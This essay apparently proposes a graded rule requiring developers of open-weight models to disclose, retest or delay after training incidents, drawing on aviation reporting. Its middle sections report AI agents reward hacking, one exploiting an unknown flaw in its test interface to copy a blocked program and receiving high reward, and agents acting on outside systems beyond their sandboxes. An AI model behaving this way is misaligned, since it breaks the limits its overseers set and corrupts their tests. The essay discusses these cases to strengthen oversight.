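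The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, publishes the reports and sends alerts about hazards. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported an unintentional mistake within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

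In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports in aviation confidential and protected the people who filed them. Danish air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and filed more than 900 in the year after. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer. But it's hard to believe that controllers made sixty times as many mistakes, so most such events must have gone unreported before the law.

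The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, but AI developers mainly fear the reactions of customers, competitors and the press, which no government can promise to prevent. NASA also receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so it can keep a pilot anonymous, whereas so few companies train leading models that a detailed description of an incident would often identify the one responsible.

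Anonymity would also defeat part of the purpose. A pilot reading about a confusing approach needs to know the airport but not who flew the plane, whereas someone about to download a model needs to know which model misbehaved. When a report reveals a fault in an aircraft, regulators can also ground every plane of that type until the fault is fixed.

The separation between two kinds of reporting does carry over. Developers could share the details of incidents with each other through a neutral body that removes names and has no power to fine anyone. The short public warning couldn't be anonymous because it would have to name the model, but a government could promise not to use it as grounds for a penalty, and fine only developers that hide an incident or describe it falsely.

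### Rivals who publish anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has pressed the objection about competition harder than any other. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes how he presented the company's open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. On this view, an American developer that delays a release loses users to Chinese models that may be no safer.

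The release of gpt-oss gives some evidence about these arguments. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks of it, without presenting comparable tests. So OpenAI's three-week delay didn't keep such models from the public. But the delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since gpt-oss still became widely used.

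The objection gets stronger as the delay gets longer. A developer that waits six months may find that its model is obsolete and that its potential users have chosen something else. The objection doesn't apply to disclosure, which takes no time. It also applies mainly to misuse. Publishing a model that tends to attack the wrong machine harms the people who use it, whatever Moonshot does.

A national rule does have limited reach. California can't compel a team in Hangzhou to write a warning, and ROME, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models all come from China. Hosting sites could do more here than governments. Developers in every country want their models on Hugging Face, so a required field on its upload form would reach them all.

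### Misbehavior in almost every training run

OpenAI writes that reward hacking has existed in AI systems for years and is present in current leading models. Most of it consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a program's version history. If these shortcuts counted as incidents, nearly every release would trigger the rule, and people would learn almost nothing from knowing that a release had triggered it.

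The ratio *L* measures how strongly an incident points to a fault in the finished weights. Suppose that 99 percent of faulty models and 90 percent of sound ones show some cheating in training. *L* is then 1.1, and seeing cheating raises the chance of a serious fault from 5 percent to only 5.5 percent. If a narrower kind of incident occurs in 30 percent of faulty models and 5 percent of sound ones, *L* is 6, and seeing that incident raises the chance from 5 percent to 24 percent. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but they show that a useful trigger must be rare in sound models.

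OpenAI's own examples suggest drawing the line at whether an agent breaks through a restriction. An agent that looks up an answer has taken a shortcut that the designers left open. Another OpenAI agent, told to recreate a software package, found an unknown security flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original program, and copied that program into its submission. The agent wondered in its reasoning whether this was allowed, went ahead, and received a high reward. The second case is far more worrying because the designers had blocked access to the program.

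Counting every shortcut would still be worthwhile inside the company, because a rising trend can justify action before any single episode does. OpenAI, for example, found that complex cheating became more frequent during one of the runs that led to its prototype. But the public doesn't necessarily need a notice about each shortcut.

### An open model in the hands of defenders

The best recent example in favor of open weights comes from Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents and wanted to use AI to help reconstruct what they had done. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but this required submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

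Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems during the analysis. Hugging Face now advises other organizations to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack.

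Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its account is specific, and the problem it describes is real. It also wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could fix part of the problem by giving known defenders a version that refuses less.

The episode is a weaker argument against delay than it looks, because Hugging Face needed a good open model and one was already available. A two-week pause in releasing GLM-5.2's successor would have made no difference in July. The episode does count against rules that would keep capable weights from defenders permanently, or for so long that attackers had much better tools. Thinking Machines makes a similar point about its own stages, saying they must move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

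Defenders also have a reason to want disclosure. Attack logs are full of hostile commands, and the model that analysts use to read them has access to sensitive systems. Someone choosing a model for that job would want to know whether it had ever acted outside its limits in training.

### Calls to publish the record

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued for more openness after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes a statement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that on July 25 Delangue asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and to share the details of the hack so that the industry could study them.

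The agents' traces, the complete records of their reasoning, commands and messages, would provide those details most fully. Hugging Face could see from its logs what the agents did to its servers, but only OpenAI had the reasoning that explained why. With traces from an open-weight model, people who download it could rebuild the situation and test their own copy in it, which a summary rarely allows.

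Publishing the full traces would have been reckless in this case, because they contained previously unknown security flaws and working passwords that the agents had found. OpenAI published selected passages and let outside investigators read more under agreed limits, which is a sensible compromise for dangerous material. In most training incidents, the agent reached only the developer's own machines, so the developer could remove the passwords and addresses and publish the rest.

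### Openness that a developer has to earn

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues go further than a trigger, proposing that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In their later article, they suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework, against a changing set of rivals and without external oversight. Thinking Machines has adopted a looser form of the idea, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

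If a developer has to demonstrate safety before publishing a model's weights, poor monitoring counts against it. Under a rule triggered by observed misbehavior, a developer that sees none may publish, even if it wasn't watching.

It is hard to define what would count as a demonstration. Current tests can't establish that a model behaves well in situations nobody tested. A strict standard could therefore prohibit open release altogether, and a lenient one would let developers pass with the tests they already run. Tiers based on capability would also miss some of the relevant models. ROME was weaker than a model anyone could already download, so it would probably have landed in the least demanding tier.

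A trigger requires the developer to account for only one behavior it has already seen, which is less demanding than proving that the model is safe in general.

### A graded rule

These arguments point toward a rule whose demands grow with the evidence. The following version is a proposal to be tested, and no developer or government has adopted it:

| If this happens before release | The developer | The duty ends |
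|---|---|---|
| A model acts on a system outside its sandbox without permission | Describes the act in the model card by the day of release | When the description is public |
| The same unwanted behavior recurs in separate runs, inside or outside the sandbox | Runs the final weights on the original tasks and publishes the count | When the count is public |
| Staff can't explain the cause of an act outside the sandbox | Delays the weights, or offers only hosted access with monitoring | When staff find the cause, or after a number of clean episodes fixed in advance |

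The first duty should depend on where the act had its effect, whether or not the model broke a barrier to get there. Irregular denied that there had been a sandbox escape in Meta's case, but that made no difference to the affected organization.

The second duty doesn't forbid anything, so a developer could publish a model that had misbehaved in 3 of 2,000 episodes, provided the model card gave the figure. Hosts and users could then decide what precautions to take. Developers would therefore lose little by reporting most incidents.

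Only the third duty can delay a release, and it needs an alternative for cases where the cause never becomes clear. If the developer commits in advance to requiring 3,000 episodes on the original tasks without misbehavior, meeting that requirement would put the rate below about one in 1,000, and it could release the weights without knowing the cause. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should decide whether the cause has been explained, because it is tempting to accept "it was probably the test environment" in the week before a launch. Since July, OpenAI has written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and a developer of open models could give this decision to the people who hold those roles on its own staff.

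The duties should also apply to models derived from the one that misbehaved. If a developer distills a smaller model from it, the duties should apply to the smaller model until it passes the same retest.

The rule depends on the developer noticing the incident, so it works only if the developer also states publicly what it monitored. A model that deceives its testers once, entirely inside the sandbox, would not trigger the rule, even though that deception makes every other test result less reliable. Adding deception to the first row would cover this case, but developers would then argue about what counts as deception, whereas a firewall log settles most disputes about an outside connection.

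### ROME, Meta and WizardLM-2 under the rule

ROME would have triggered all three duties because the agent connected to an outside machine, violations recurred over several runs, and the cause is still unsettled. The team would have had to put a warning in the January card, rerun the finished model on its tasks, and withhold the weights until it had either an explanation or enough clean episodes. This would have changed the release substantially but probably prevented little harm, because few people seem to have downloaded the model. The larger benefit would have been to other teams training agents in similar sandboxes, which would have learned about the problem and its measured rate in January. This assumes a rule without the size thresholds in current law.

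In Meta's case, the rule would have treated the two releases differently. Meta released Muse Glimmer before explaining why its model had attacked a real organization. Because Glimmer was distilled from Muse Spark, Meta would have had to wait, offer it as a hosted service first, or show that the misbehavior did not recur in a retest. The rule would have mattered most here because far more people downloaded Glimmer than downloaded ROME.

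Under the rule, Muse Spark Open might still have been released on the same day. Ten weeks is plenty of time to rebuild Irregular's test and run it thousands of times, and Meta may have done so. The rule would have required Meta to mention the break-in in the card and, if the behavior had recurred, to publish how many times it did.

The graded rule would not have stopped the release of WizardLM-2, because there was no misbehavior to trigger it. Microsoft already had a stricter requirement, and the team uploaded the weights without meeting it. A graded rule would fail in the same way at any company where researchers can publish a model before anyone has checked the incident log.

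### How to find out whether it works

Developers could try the rule on their own records before anyone makes it binding. A company that has published ten models could count from its logs how often each row would have applied, how many days the third row would have added, and how often retests still showed the behavior.

The answers could count for or against the rule. If the first row applied to nearly every release, the definition would be too broad. If none of 30 retests showed the behavior, probably fewer than 10 percent of such faults survive into the finished weights, and the third row would be hard to justify for ordinary incidents. If most retests still showed the behavior, even a developer that dislikes delays would have reason to run them.

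Reporting needs monitoring once a rule is in force. In Denmark, the number of reports rose steeply after the law changed. If disclosed incidents fell after a rule took effect while agent training kept growing, the most likely explanation would be that developers had stopped looking for incidents or stopped reporting them. The duties would then need to become lighter or the protection stronger.
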